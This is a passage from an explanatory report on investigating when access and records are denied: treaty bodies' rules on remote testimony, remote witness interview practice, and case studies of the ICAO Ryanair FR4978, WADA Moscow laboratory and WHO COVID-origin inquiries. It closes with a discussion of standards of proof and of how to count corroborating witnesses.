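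The CEDAW Committee, named after the initials of the women's convention, has a less helpful rule. Under the 2001 text of its rules, visits may include hearings "with the consent of the State party concerned". A government would argue that, because the rules mention hearings only as part of a visit, the committee can't hold them anywhere else. But the same rule protects both people who take part in hearings and people who meet the designated members, so it recognises conversations that are not hearings.

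Rule 83 lets the women's committee obtain information from individuals in whatever form and manner it decides. That power applies before an inquiry opens, which slightly weakens the argument for remote hearings, but rule 84 lets the committee conduct the inquiry itself as it sees fit. If members still had doubts, a two-thirds majority could suspend the hearing rule for that one case under rule 94, provided this did not conflict with the convention. Article 8 of the protocol would not prevent this, because it requires consent only for the visit.

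The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child is in a similar position. Its *Rules of procedure under the Optional Protocol* (2021) provide for hearings "during the visits" and separately allow the committee to seek information from individuals, including children. They mention video only for individual complaints, where the committee may question people in person or by video or teleconference. A state could point out that the committee knew how to provide for video hearings and did not do so for inquiries. That is a fair argument against calling a remote interview a "hearing", but a weak one against holding the interview, because rule 36 lets the members decide their methods of work.

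In an inquiry under either protocol, it is therefore safer to treat testimony taken outside the country as information from an individual. The witness can still promise to tell the truth. The Committee against Torture asks witnesses for an oath or a solemn declaration, and the women's committee requires a declaration. In both cases the witness promises to tell the truth and to respect the confidentiality of the proceedings. The children's committee's hearing rule requires no such promise. These rules don't require the witness to be in the same room, and they set no penalty for a false declaration. A declaration is still worth asking for, because it gives the interviewer a natural point at which to explain how seriously the committee will take the account and why the witness shouldn't discuss it with others.

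The consent of the country hosting exiles can matter more in practice, because members of an inquiry need its permission to enter and meet them in person. Bangladesh would not let the ILO commission in.

### The end of hybrid meetings

The UN Committee against Torture had long let non-governmental organisations, national human rights institutions and UN bodies join its closed meetings remotely. In its June 2024 annual report, it complained that these hybrid meetings had stopped suddenly in January, and that this had harmed its work and made it harder for outside groups to take part. It asked states to support keeping all multilingual hybrid meetings as part of "a properly resourced session".

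Many of these meetings concern states' periodic reports, but the loss of remote access could also affect an inquiry when the committee wants to question the people who compiled a dossier. An organisation that can't join remotely has to send someone to Geneva, which costs money and may reveal to its government that it is talking to the committee. The organisation should ask the secretariat what remote access the session will have before offering to bring a witness.

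To interview a witness remotely, two designated members need a secure connection and usually one interpreter, much less than a multilingual session of the whole committee needs. The members who ran the Belarus inquiry were used to working remotely. In June 2023, shortly after the committee adopted their report, Ana Racu gave a remote presentation to a workshop organised by an Indonesian commission, and Claude Heller took part remotely in a meeting in Fiji.

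### When a remote interview is worth the risk

Professional guidance is more cautious than the committees' rules. The Institute for International Criminal Investigations (IICI 2023), which first issued its guidelines on remote interviewing in August 2021, advises that meeting in person generally gives the best chance of an effective, ethical and safe interview. It strongly discourages remote interviews with people in unsafe places, victims and eyewitnesses of traumatic crimes, suspects, insiders, and anyone else who is critically important to the investigation. Nearly every useful witness in a torture inquiry belongs to at least one of these groups.

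IICI still allows these interviews under strict conditions. The investigation must have a pressing need for the interview, sound written procedures and a risk assessment that it keeps under review. The interviewer must be highly experienced and have a good video connection, with vetted people near the witness who can help during the call and afterwards. IICI does not accept the lack of an alternative as a sufficient reason, and would often prefer investigators to find another source or wait until they can meet the witness. It also doubts claims of urgency in human rights fact-finding unless the interview would add something important to what is already public.

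Waiting makes sense for a prosecutor who may get into the country after a change of government. It helps a treaty body less, because a committee that has been refused a visit has no date to wait for. But IICI's question about what the interview would add is a good one. In the Belarus inquiry, one more victim's testimony might have changed little, whereas a former prosecutor could have explained why investigators had opened no criminal cases. Interviewing the former prosecutor would also have been riskier, because that witness was an insider.

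Investigators can often avoid the choice by travelling to a third country. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *Restricted access interviews*, an Australian guide that IICI's own guidelines were written to accompany, notes that investigators can meet refugees and asylum seekers in person outside the country they fled. In 2026, a UN commission on the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo held more than 50 online consultations and more than 30 meetings in person, some of them in the capital, Kinshasa, according to allAfrica. Poor security and public health conditions kept it out of the eastern city of Goma, which it still hoped to visit. The commission had made no findings at that stage. Video calls are a sensible way to hold early background conversations, because these don't require a victim to describe an attack.

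Guidance on telephone interviews differs. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, the UN human rights office's guide for investigators, reproduces the methods of the 2009 UN mission on the Gaza conflict without objecting to its use of the telephone. That mission conducted 188 individual interviews, most of them in person, and telephoned people it could not meet. The Institute for International Criminal Investigations (IICI) would allow audio-only interviews with high-risk witnesses only in highly exceptional circumstances, and it considers a trauma-sensitive interview nearly or wholly impossible by voice or text alone. IICI's position is more persuasive for victims of torture. A telephone call seems adequate for asking a hospital administrator about admission dates, provided that neither person is in danger.

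These preferences come from practice. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre drew on the experience of more than 30 investigators, as well as members of UN commissions and UN human rights staff. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, adds that investigators have found it increasingly difficult to gather testimony in person. Investigators know how calls go wrong, but their experience can't establish whether witnesses remember less, or lie more successfully, on a screen than in person. Investigators who interview remotely should therefore record the conditions of each interview so that readers can take them into account.

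### From first contact to stored account

A confidential inquiry can't advertise for witnesses the way the Gaza mission did, with a public call for submissions. Its members have to work through people who already know the witnesses. The UN guide suggests asking human rights organisations directly, because their published reports may leave out contact details. It also recommends local groups that provide medical care or schooling. Each witness can then name others who were present. It is better to find witnesses through several unconnected sources, because a single organisation that provided them all would also decide which experiences the inquiry hears about.

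Investigators should assess the risks before they contact a witness. IICI asks for a full assessment even when the witness approached the investigators and says there is no danger, and even in a country that seems safe. An exile in Warsaw, for example, may have parents in Minsk who could face reprisals. If an intermediary will make the first contact, the interviewer should personally assess and brief the intermediary beforehand.

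Before a remote interview, IICI advises checking the law where the interview will take place and where the evidence might later be used. Some legal systems may exclude remote testimony or require a signature that the witness can't give from a distance, and some may ban the encrypted application the investigators want to use. The witness also needs a private room and enough electricity for the whole interview. It is best to test the connection on an earlier day, without discussing anything sensitive.

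The interpreter needs as much vetting as the intermediary. An interpreter from the witness's own small exile community may know the witness's family, and one from the other side of a conflict may make the witness reluctant to speak. The investigator can describe the interpreter beforehand and ask whether the witness objects. Under the Committee against Torture's rules, interpreters not already bound by a UN oath must solemnly declare that they will work honestly and impartially and keep the proceedings confidential.

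At the start of the interview, the investigator should explain who is asking, why, and what the inquiry will do to keep the witness's identity and information confidential, without promising protection it can't provide. The UN guide treats consent as a set of separate permissions. A witness may allow the inquiry to describe an incident in a public report without a name, but refuse to let it pass the account to another UN body or the International Criminal Court. The investigator should write down each answer. If the witness can't sign a form, a recording of spoken consent may serve, provided it is safe to keep.

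The interviewer should first let the witness give their account without interruption, then ask open questions, and then specific ones. The UN guide tells interviewers to ask how the witness knows each fact, because people often mix what they saw with what others told them. It also suggests using sketches and photographs. On a video call, a former detainee can draw a corridor and hold the drawing up to the camera. Witnesses may tire sooner remotely than in person, so the interview needs more breaks. It should still be as complete as possible, because investigators rarely get a second chance to interview the same person.

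An audio recording makes the account more accurate, especially with an interpreter, but it can endanger the witness if someone seizes or copies it. The investigator therefore needs permission to record and should sometimes choose not to. Under the UN guide, interviewers should write up their notes promptly, include the limits of the witness's consent, and give enough detail for a colleague who knows nothing about the incident to understand it. Names are best stored separately from accounts and linked to them by a code. IICI warns that storing sensitive evidence online is likely to create risks that investigators can't manage.

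Witnesses often also send photographs, videos or medical papers. For these, the Berkeley Protocol, a UN-backed standard for investigating with material from the internet, is more useful than an interview guide. The investigator should keep an untouched copy of each file, note who sent it and when, and crop or enlarge only a second copy. Calculating a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the original also helps, because a later change to the file would change the hash.

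Doctors have their own standard, the Istanbul Protocol, a UN manual on documenting torture that was revised in 2022. Clinicians using it assess how far their physical and psychological findings agree with the person's account. A psychologist can do much of that work remotely, but a doctor can't press on a badly healed bone or test for lost sensation by video. A trusted doctor near the witness can do the physical examination while a specialist joins remotely. The UN guide also suggests having a forensic pathologist check whether an autopsy report reflects the injuries visible in photographs of the body.

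### How remote testimony goes wrong

People who have escaped a country are seldom typical of those who stayed. They may have had more money, better contacts or closer ties to the opposition. The problem becomes visible when the witnesses come mostly from one city, one month or one organisation. IICI adds that remote methods can exclude people with little access to technology, including some who are disabled, older, poor or rural, and that people in refugee camps may struggle to find a private place to talk. Investigators can list their witnesses by place, date and background as they go, then look for people to fill the gaps. Geographical gaps are especially serious for the Committee against Torture because of how it defines systematic torture.

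Witnesses can also influence one another without meaning to. Members of a family that has discussed an arrest for a year may all report details that only one of them saw. Signs of this include identical unusual phrases, the same mistake about a date, and fluent descriptions of things the witness could not have observed. Deliberate coaching can produce much the same signs. The first precaution is to interview people separately. The Congo commission heard 35 organisations in group meetings, which are useful for background but poor for testimony. The interviewer can also ask who else has questioned the witness and whether the witness has read other accounts, then ask about details that nobody would think to rehearse, such as where the guards left their coats. Similar descriptions of a torture method do not by themselves prove anything improper, since officers in one building may well have used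 it on everyone.

If a witness starts giving very short answers or looking away from the camera, someone else may be in the room. Before the interview, the interviewer and the witness should agree on an ordinary sentence that means "stop now" and a harmless topic to switch to. The interviewer can also ask the witness to show the room, or have a vetted helper check it. If the interview was not private, the UN guide says investigators should take that into account when they assess what the witness said. The call may also be intercepted without any sign, so the only defence is to get technical advice beforehand from someone who knows the country and the equipment.

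Remote interviews make distress harder to notice and harder to treat. On video, the interviewer may see a witness go silent, shake or lose track of the present, but can't sit with them afterwards. IICI therefore wants psychological support in place before the interview starts, a plan for ending it safely, and follow-up. The interviewer shouldn't make a victim recount an assault again if a reliable earlier statement already describes it. The UN guide also warns against treating inconsistency or hesitation as dishonesty, because trauma can cause both. IICI unreservedly opposes remote interviews with children in this kind of investigation. The children's committee's rules allow hearings with children during visits, with safeguards, so if a visit is refused, investigators may have to rely on doctors and other adults to learn what happened to children.

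An impostor may want to discredit the inquiry with a false story or find out what its members know. Software can now change a face and voice during a live call, so a match with a passport photograph doesn't prove who is speaking. Investigators should be particularly careful when someone contacts them unprompted with unusually complete evidence. They should confirm the person's identity through a second contact who has known them for some time, then ask about things that other former detainees have described independently, such as the route from the gate to the cells. For documents, the UN guide recommends help from someone local who would notice a missing stamp or a misplaced signature. A real witness may fail one of these checks, for example because they were blindfolded and can't describe the route.

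### The Iran mission's interviews and other evidence

Remote interviewing depends on communications that the accused state may control. Protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. On 8 January 2026, during the most violent phase, the government shut down the internet and mobile networks. Virtually all digital communications except landline telephones stopped for two days, according to a summary of the UN fact-finding mission's report by the Center for Human Rights in Iran (2026), an advocacy group. The Center writes that the shutdown lasted nearly five months, while The National reports more than five. Either way, many witnesses inside Iran would have been unable to make a good video call, which is IICI's minimum, until late spring.

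The mission's September 2026 report drew on 73 interviews. The Center doesn't break them down by location or channel, so we can infer little from the total about how well remote interviewing worked. The total is small for protests in more than 200 cities, and averages fewer than three interviews per province. The mission also used satellite images, photographs, videos, medical records and information from experts and human rights organisations.

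Each kind of evidence could fill gaps in the others. Witnesses reported long bursts of automatic gunfire and people shot from behind. Videos that the mission verified showed armed security personnel firing towards crowds from rooftops, and medical evidence showed pellet wounds to the eyes, head and chest. The head of one Tehran hospital reported that more than 700 people had sought treatment for eye injuries in three days. The mission still could not establish a definitive number of casualties, because the government's figures lacked detail and conflicted with those from other organisations.

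According to the UN guide, investigators need a place and an approximate date from witnesses or the press before they can use satellite images. Images from before and after an incident can then show damage and narrow down when it happened, but they may not show how the incident unfolded.

The crackdown also distorted written records. Some injured protesters avoided hospitals because security forces were searching the wards for them, so medical records probably understate the number of wounded. The authorities made some families sign statements that blamed "terrorists" for a relative's death or falsely said the relative had belonged to the security forces. Investigators who receive such a statement need to ask the family how they came to sign it.

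## Working without the records in aviation, doping and pandemic investigations

Witnesses can show that police in many cities beat detainees in the same way. They help much less when a case depends on the minute an email reached a server, or on whether someone deleted a test result from a database. Investigators need technical records to answer those questions, and the party under investigation often holds them.

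In the past decade, three international bodies have had to investigate without all the records they needed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, investigated an airliner that landed in Belarus after a false bomb threat, and eventually blamed senior Belarusian officials. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) investigated a Moscow laboratory that had hidden positive tests, and WADA won most of its case. An advisory group to the World Health Organization (WHO) looked for the origin of COVID-19 but could not settle the question.

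### Flight FR4978 and the missing email

On 23 May 2021, as a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius was entering Belarusian airspace, an air traffic controller in Minsk told the pilots that they had a bomb on board and recommended that they land at Minsk. They landed there, and nobody found a bomb. Belarusian officers detained the opposition journalist Raman Pratasevich and his partner, Sofia Sapega.

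Four days later, ICAO's Council, a body of 36 states, ordered a fact-finding investigation under article 55(e) of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The article lets the Council investigate avoidable obstacles to international air navigation when a state asks. *Address by the Council President of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (Sciacchitano, 2022) distinguished this from an accident investigation, which states conduct themselves.

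Belarus refused the Committee against Torture a visit in 2022, but it had admitted ICAO's team from 23 to 26 August 2021. The team interviewed staff and inspected the airport. According to ICAO's final report, *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022), the team still could not get the records it needed to test Belarus's explanation.

Belarus said that Minsk airport had received a bomb threat by email at 09:25 (all times UTC) and that an airport official had phoned the control centre at 09:28. The controller warned the pilots just before 09:31, so Belarus's explanation depended on the 09:25 email. The sender had used a Swiss email service, and the Swiss authorities gave data about the account to Lithuania, which passed it to ICAO. The account had sent six emails, all to airports on or near the route. The only one to Minsk was sent at 09:56:45, 26 minutes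 after the warning.

The airport's server logs, or the email file with its metadata, could have shown whether an earlier message existed. The team saw saved email files during its visit but received only a screenshot. When the team asked for the files, Belarus said it no longer had them. The airport said it kept messages in that mailbox for only seven days, but this can't explain the loss of saved files that still existed three months after the flight. Investigators should copy files during the visit in which they are shown them.

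Belarus withheld the phone records, saying that its constitution protects private communications. It also said the airport's video recordings had expired, although short extracts from them appeared in a documentary-style film that Belarus gave the ICAO team. ICAO found no satisfactory reason for the loss, since Belarus had opened a criminal investigation on the day of the flight that was still open.

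Missing records don't always mean concealment. The operations manual normally required the captain to cut power to the cockpit voice recorder after landing if there had been a mayday call. A manager at the airline told the captain not to, because the aircraft had no fault and the airline wanted it to continue to Vilnius as soon as possible. The recorder therefore kept running and overwrote most of the pilots' conversation.

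The team could not question the controller either. Belarus said he had not returned from summer leave and that it had no way to contact him. The controller, Oleg Golegov, had left the country with his family in July 2021, according to Meduza's *UN aviation agency releases fact-finding report on Ryanair incident in Belarus* (2022).

In its first report, given to member states on 17 January 2022, ICAO concluded that the threat was deliberately false but said it was "unable to attribute" the act to any individual or state (Malay Mail, 2022). According to FlightGlobal, ICAO thought the diversion could have been a "tenable option" if the early email had arrived. The Swiss data had cast serious doubt on Belarus's story but could not show who was behind the threat.

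### What the controller supplied

In December 2021, Poland announced that its security agency had an account and materials from a direct witness. US prosecutors then charged four Belarusian officials with conspiracy to commit aircraft piracy. On 31 January 2022, the Council asked the team to continue, partly because of "newly emerging information" (ICAO, 2022). With American help, the team questioned the controller by video on 2 June.

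By the controller's account, the operation began before the plane left Athens at 07:29. At about 07:10, his supervisor told him that a Ryanair plane coming from Ukraine had a bomb on board and should land at Minsk. The head of Belarus's air navigation company had just entered the control room with a stranger, whom the controller took for an officer of the KGB, the state security service. The controller expected officials to destroy the usual recordings, so he used his smartphone to record his exchanges with the pilots and the people around him.

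On the recording, the pilots ask where the threat came from, and the stranger answers that it was a mass mailing to all airports. The sender had emailed each airport separately, so he could not have learned this even from a genuine early copy in Minsk. The pilots ask for the threat's colour code. Under the airline's procedures, its operations centre should have assessed the threat and set the code, but the pilots could not reach the centre. The stranger replies, "let it be red". Red meant that the threat was credible and the plane should land at the nearest suitable airport. The pilots declared an emergency two minutes later.

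The controller had also recorded a meeting on 1 June 2021 at which the company's deputy head had him and his supervisor amend their statements. The deputy head dictated that the supervisor had heard of the threat by mobile phone at about 09:28, and told the controller to date the amended statement the 28th. After asking whether a landline was recorded, he said he would ask the technicians to "remove it all". ICAO said this appeared to refer to removing operational recordings. The Russian verb could also mean "retrieve", so the dictation is the stronger evidence.

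The controller had signed a statement that mentioned none of this and later retracted it, which made him a weaker witness. Belarus called his recording a forgery. It also complained that ICAO had relied on an anonymous source without a proper expert examination and had ignored the controller's written statements, according to the Belarusian state news agency BelTA's *Belarus slams ICAO's report on Ryanair Flight 4978 incident* (2022). The complaint about the statements is wrong, because ICAO described the controller's statement and recorded his explanation for withdrawing it.

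The charge of forgery is harder to dismiss completely. Sciacchitano said the team had compared the phone recording with recordings it already held. That comparison could confirm the radio exchanges but could not by itself rule out editing of the conversation in the room. However, the conversation fits closely with the radio exchanges. In the transcript, the supervisor or the stranger repeatedly supplies an answer moments before the controller gives it to the pilots, so a forger would have had to fit invented speech into the pauses before those replies.

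The new evidence changed the attribution in two stages. The team's July 2022 report concluded that the control centre had passed on the false threat on instructions from an "unidentified individual who had been given access" to it. On 18 July the Council went further, concluding that senior government officials had given the instructions and that Belarus had broken article 4 of the Chicago Convention, which forbids using civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the treaty's aims. The Council said it relied on the team's facts, according to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022).

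The controller's account gave the Council some support, because he said the head of the air navigation company had accompanied the stranger. But the team never identified the man, and the Council's members are states with interests of their own. Russia's representative objected strongly to blaming Belarus, but ICAO's full Assembly endorsed the Council's decision that autumn. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2025) records that Belarus had reported no action in response by June 2025.

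### Two copies of the Moscow laboratory's database

WADA's investigators already had a copy of the disputed records when they gained access to the Moscow laboratory. In 2016, reports commissioned by WADA had exposed a Russian doping scheme. From at least 2011 to 2015, the scheme's organisers had the laboratory report positive samples as clean, then had urine samples swapped so that later tests would not reveal the deception. WADA sought the laboratory's information management system, the database of its tests, to prosecute the athletes who had benefited (WADA, 2021). Russia's Investigative Committee, a state criminal investigation agency, controlled the data. The Russian authorities refused access, citing the committee's investigation, according to the news site The Sports Integrity Initiative (2021).

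The Sports Integrity Initiative reports that in October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA an extract from the database covering January 2012 to August 2015. The extract contained initial positive results that the laboratory had not reported to WADA's system or followed up with confirmation tests. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS, 2024) describes these results in a later case brought by the biathlete Svetlana Sleptsova.

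The extract was valuable, but Russia could claim that someone had invented the results, so WADA still needed the official database. It used what leverage it had in September 2018, when it reinstated the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) under strict conditions that included handing over the laboratory's data. WADA's experts entered the laboratory from 10 to 17 January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes.

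WADA could now compare the two copies. If the extract listed a positive result that was missing from the official copy, somebody had either deleted it in Moscow or added it to the extract. Comparing the copies can't show which, so investigators also have to look for traces of tampering on the disks. According to *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, a summary in Doping.nl's database of doping decisions, WADA alleged that somebody had back-dated data, formatted disks, deleted database back-ups and securely erased files. A forged extract couldn't explain these traces on the laboratory's own equipment.

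WADA says the Russian authorities manipulated the data before its experts copied them and while the experts were in the building making the copy. Without an earlier copy, the experts would have had no list of results to check the official version against. They might still have noticed that files had been erased, but they would have struggled to establish what the files had contained.

The Investigative Committee blamed Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, for altering the database remotely. That theory fits poorly with the committee's own control of the data, and it did not prevent an arbitration ruling against RUSADA. In its award of 17 December 2020, CAS (2020) partially upheld WADA's request, finding that RUSADA had broken the World Anti-Doping Code by failing to ensure that WADA received the authentic database and the underlying analytical data. The sanctions were to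 last two years, half the period WADA had proposed.

The court did not need to show that RUSADA had handled the data. The award's headnote lists "strict liability of a signatory", so the agency could be responsible without being at fault. RUSADA (2021) complained that it was being penalised over data "to which RUSADA never had any access". The objection has some merit, because a testing body can't command a criminal investigation agency. But if the court had accepted it, a government could have avoided any penalty by giving the duty to one agency and the evidence to another. RUSADA also rejected the findings of manipulation as one-sided and insufficiently proven, but announced in January 2021 that it would not challenge the award.

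The award did not bring back the missing records. CAS ordered RUSADA to do everything possible to find the authentic data for the affected cases, but RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over them, according to Athletics Illustrated. The whistleblower's extract could show that a result had disappeared, but its database entries could not replace the underlying measurements.

### The search for the origin of COVID-19

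The WHO's investigators had no comparable copy of the records. The Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a panel of 27 independent experts that met from November 2021, worked from scientific papers, published intelligence statements, presentations and its own closed discussions. It issued a first report in June 2022 and published WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* on 27 June 2025.

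WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from people who caught the virus early in the pandemic. These might have helped show how early cases were related. It also asked for more detail about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and about the work and biosafety conditions in the city's laboratories. By the time of the June 2025 report, China had shared none of this with WHO or the group.

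Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive* quotes the group's chair, Marietjie Venter, as saying that China had provided the early sequences. The quotation is probably a slip, because it is contradicted by WHO's own release and by its Director-General, quoted in CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

The group did get some evidence from the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. Genetic data from samples that China's disease control agency had collected there appeared on GISAID, an international platform for sharing virus data. The samples contained traces of several wild species that could have carried the virus, and older photographs showed raccoon dogs and other animals on sale at the same stalls. According to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, this was further evidence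 that susceptible animals had been at the market, but it did not prove where the virus came from, because an infected person or animal could have brought it there. To find the source, investigators would have needed to trace the animals back to their suppliers, which nobody had done comprehensively.

The group concluded that "the weight of available evidence" suggested a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It found no evidence that anyone had deliberately manipulated the virus in a laboratory, and no sign that it had circulated outside China before December 2019. It could neither confirm nor exclude a laboratory accident, Saudi Gazette reports, and its members disagreed. WHO's Director-General said all hypotheses had to remain open.

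That conclusion covers only the "available" evidence. Some market data had become public, but the requested information about the laboratories had not, so the balance of evidence partly reflected what the group could see. Venter also described the laboratory hypothesis as unsupported by scientific evidence. That may be right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because the group had not received the records that could test the hypothesis. China's silence does not favour either explanation, because a government might withhold records to hide an accident, to hide poor control of the animal trade, or simply to keep foreigners from investigating.

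Governments other than China also withheld information. WHO had asked them for their intelligence reports on the origin of the virus, but neither WHO nor SAGO had received the reports or the data behind them. An inquiry can't weigh a government's confidential conclusion as evidence if it can't examine the basis for it. In August 2025 the news agency IPS (2025) quoted a critic who thought SAGO had added almost nothing to what independent investigators had already found. This criticism is harsh, given that SAGO depended largely on published material.

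### Why the outcomes differed

The investigators in Minsk and Moscow made progress because they had evidence that the accused party did not control. Both teams were let in, but access did not decide the outcome. In Minsk, ICAO's team saw email files that it could not later obtain, and in Moscow, WADA's team copied a database that somebody was still altering.

| Investigation | Records withheld or altered | Evidence from outside | Result |
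|---|---|---|---|
| Flight FR4978 | Email files, server logs, phone records, video | Swiss email data; later, the controller's testimony and recordings | No attribution in January 2022; Council blamed senior Belarusian officials in July |
| Moscow laboratory | Test database and underlying data | Whistleblower's extract of the database | CAS found RUSADA non-compliant in December 2020 |
| Origin of COVID-19 | Early virus sequences, details of market animals, laboratory information | Partial market data and photographs, but no copy of the missing records and no insider with them | Animal origin favoured, laboratory accident not excluded |

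Independent copies of records and insiders provide different kinds of evidence. The Swiss data contradicted Belarus's timetable but did not identify anyone. The controller could describe who had come into the room and what they had told him to say, and his recordings made his account much harder to dismiss. In Moscow, the whistleblower's extract let WADA identify missing results, although a court still had to decide whom to hold responsible.

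The two ICAO reports provide the best evidence that an insider can change a result. ICAO examined the same flight twice within six months, and the main new evidence in the second report came from the controller. The Polish and American investigations don't separately explain the changed result, because they also relied on him. However, the ICAO team might never have reached him without American help, so his evidence was not enough on its own.

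The comparison with COVID-19 is much weaker. WADA could make Russia's return to good standing depend on handing over data, and ICAO could draw on criminal investigations in several countries, while WHO could only ask for data. ICAO and WADA also wanted to know what people had done with an email and a database, whereas SAGO was looking for a natural event or an accident that perhaps nobody noticed at the time. An insider could not supply test results if no one tested the right animals in late 2019.

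Three cases can therefore show that outside records may rescue an investigation, but not how often they do or whether an inquiry must fail without them. Any such comparison also leaves out cases where tampering succeeded completely, because investigators who have only an altered copy may never realise that anything is missing. It is still sensible to ask at the start who else might hold a copy, such as an email provider abroad or, after an AI incident, a customer with its own logs.

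## From evidence to finding

Independence matters as much for testimony as it did for the Swiss email data. A hundred accounts in a committee's files may be a hundred separate pieces of evidence, or two or three that many people have repeated. The committee also has to decide how sure it must be before it turns an allegation into a finding.

### The standards side by side

A standard of proof is how sure an investigator must be before stating something as a finding. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't meet that standard.

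"Reliable information" and "well-founded indications" are tests for opening a procedure. The UN Committee against Torture decided that the submission on Belarus met both tests nearly two years before it found systematic torture. Campaigners and governments misread such a decision when they quote or attack it as a verdict.

UN commissions of inquiry usually publish what they have "reasonable grounds to believe". This roughly means that the information would satisfy a careful, ordinary observer that the event happened. Lawyers commonly place this standard a little below "more likely than not". The International Criminal Court uses the same wording for the standard needed to issue an arrest warrant, but it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

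Civil courts in England and other common-law countries decide whether a claim is more likely true than false, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is mainly a standard for criminal trials. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states, also uses the phrase, but it accepts that sufficiently strong, clear and consistent inferences can meet the standard.

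| Standard | Roughly how sure | Who uses it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable information | The material deserves to be taken seriously | Treaty bodies, before opening an inquiry |
| Well-founded indications | Specific signs point to systematic torture | Committee against Torture, before opening an inquiry |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A careful observer would be satisfied, though doubt may remain | UN commissions of inquiry, in published findings; International Criminal Court, for arrest warrants |
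| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Civil courts in common-law countries, at judgment |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No other reasonable explanation is left | Criminal courts, for convictions; European Court of Human Rights, at judgment |

The standard a treaty body applies when it concludes an inquiry is harder to identify. The Committee against Torture did not name one in its published account of its Belarus inquiry. It called its conclusion "inescapable", which suggests a very high standard, but did not say which other explanations it had considered and ruled out.

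Treaty bodies are often just as vague when they decide individual complaints. Casalin, Dembour and Klocker's *Questions of Evidence in the UN Human Rights Treaty Bodies' Individual Communications Procedure* (2026), a collection of studies by academics and practitioners, describes the evidentiary basis of those decisions as weak. One chapter discusses what standard of proof a committee should have to meet to find a pattern of violations. Its author thinks proof beyond reasonable doubt would burden complainants too heavily, since it was designed to protect criminal defendants. The author also expects critics to consider the balance of probabilities too low a standard for so serious a charge, and suggests "clear and convincing evidence" as a compromise, but leaves the choice open as a matter of policy.

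For a confidential inquiry the compromise seems right. The state can't appeal and the public can't examine the evidence, so a bare 51 per cent probability is too little. But if the committee had to exclude every reasonable doubt, a state could protect itself by keeping investigators out of its prisons. The committee should say in its report which standard it used, and it may need different standards for different findings. For example, it could be nearly certain that police beat detainees but only think it likely that a minister knew.

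### What counts as corroboration

Corroboration is support for an account from a source that does not depend on it. Two newspaper stories that quote the same former prisoner do not corroborate each other, because both depend on what the prisoner said. A hospital record made on the night the prisoner describes would corroborate the prisoner's statement, because the mistakes or lies that could make the statement false would not have produced the record.

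Sources can be independent on one point and not on another. A doctor who examines a former prisoner after he testifies doesn't rely on his memory of how a bone broke, so the examination adds evidence about the injury even though the number of witnesses hasn't changed, but it adds none about who broke the bone. The investigator should therefore ask which part of the account each piece of evidence supports.

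If unconnected people describe the same agency using the same method in several places, coincidence becomes a poor explanation. The Committee against Torture relied on this kind of agreement in its first Egypt inquiry. Such pattern evidence works only if the accounts could have disagreed. If an organisation selects ten testimonies because they describe electric shocks, their agreement shows only how the organisation chose them. An investigator should ask how many people the organisation interviewed in all, and what the others said.

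### Do committees recycle the same witnesses?

Governments often complain that human rights reports cite one another until a few stories look like a consensus. The Belarus account gives this complaint some support. The committee wrote that other UN bodies, the Moscow Mechanism expert and further sources had corroborated the organisations' allegations, but some items on its list could hardly do that. Four were Human Rights Council resolutions, which governments vote on without questioning witnesses. Others were statements in which UN experts referred to reports of documented cases. One investigative group appears twice, once alone and once as co-author of the forensic assessment of 50 cases. The published account doesn't show how many of those 50 people were among the 112 whose testimonies came with the original complaint.

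None of this shows that the finding was wrong. The list also includes investigations by people with their own mandates, such as the High Commissioner's examination and the Moscow Mechanism report. But readers can't tell how many separate groups of witnesses the account relies on, and the committee could have given that number without naming anyone.

A government can check much of a collective submission without complainants' names, although Belarus objected that it couldn't verify one. It knows which officers were on duty at a given station on a given night, how many people they were holding, and whether anyone called an ambulance. Investigators can help by sending the state a list of incidents by place, date and unit. They have to leave out some incidents, because on a quiet night at a small station the date alone may identify the detainee.

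The UN Committee against Torture gave its best reply to these objections in an unrelated case, *A.Y. v. Switzerland* (2022), which concerned whether Switzerland could return a woman to Eritrea. Switzerland argued that the Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International reports she cited relied solely on people who had left the country. It added that a UN commission of inquiry on Eritrea, which had been unable to enter the country, had only passed on what third parties told it.

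The committee answered that if any sources deserved less weight, they were those with a clear interest in what they reported. These were more likely to be government agents, or people still in Eritrea who might face reprisals for criticising the government. Exiles were arguably no longer living under censorship, so accounts drawn widely from them and from civil society were more likely to be reliable. The committee also refused to treat Eritrea's rejection of a visit as a reason to dismiss the commission's report, because doing so would discourage states from engaging with human rights bodies. It noted that Switzerland had identified no specific sign of duress and no reliable source that contradicted the testimony.

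This is a good answer to the claim that exiles are worthless as witnesses, but it has limits. People seeking asylum still have interests of their own, even when they are free from censorship. The argument about discouraging states is a reason not to reward refusal, but it doesn't make any particular account more likely to be true. The answer also doesn't address duplication, since a hundred uncensored reports could all trace back to the same five people.

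To avoid counting the same witness twice, investigators have to trace each report back to the people behind it. They can give every witness a code, record which reports rely on which codes, group the reports that share witnesses, and count the groups. If an organisation won't reveal its witnesses even in confidence, investigators should count its report as one source, or leave it out of the count if it may rely on people they have already counted.

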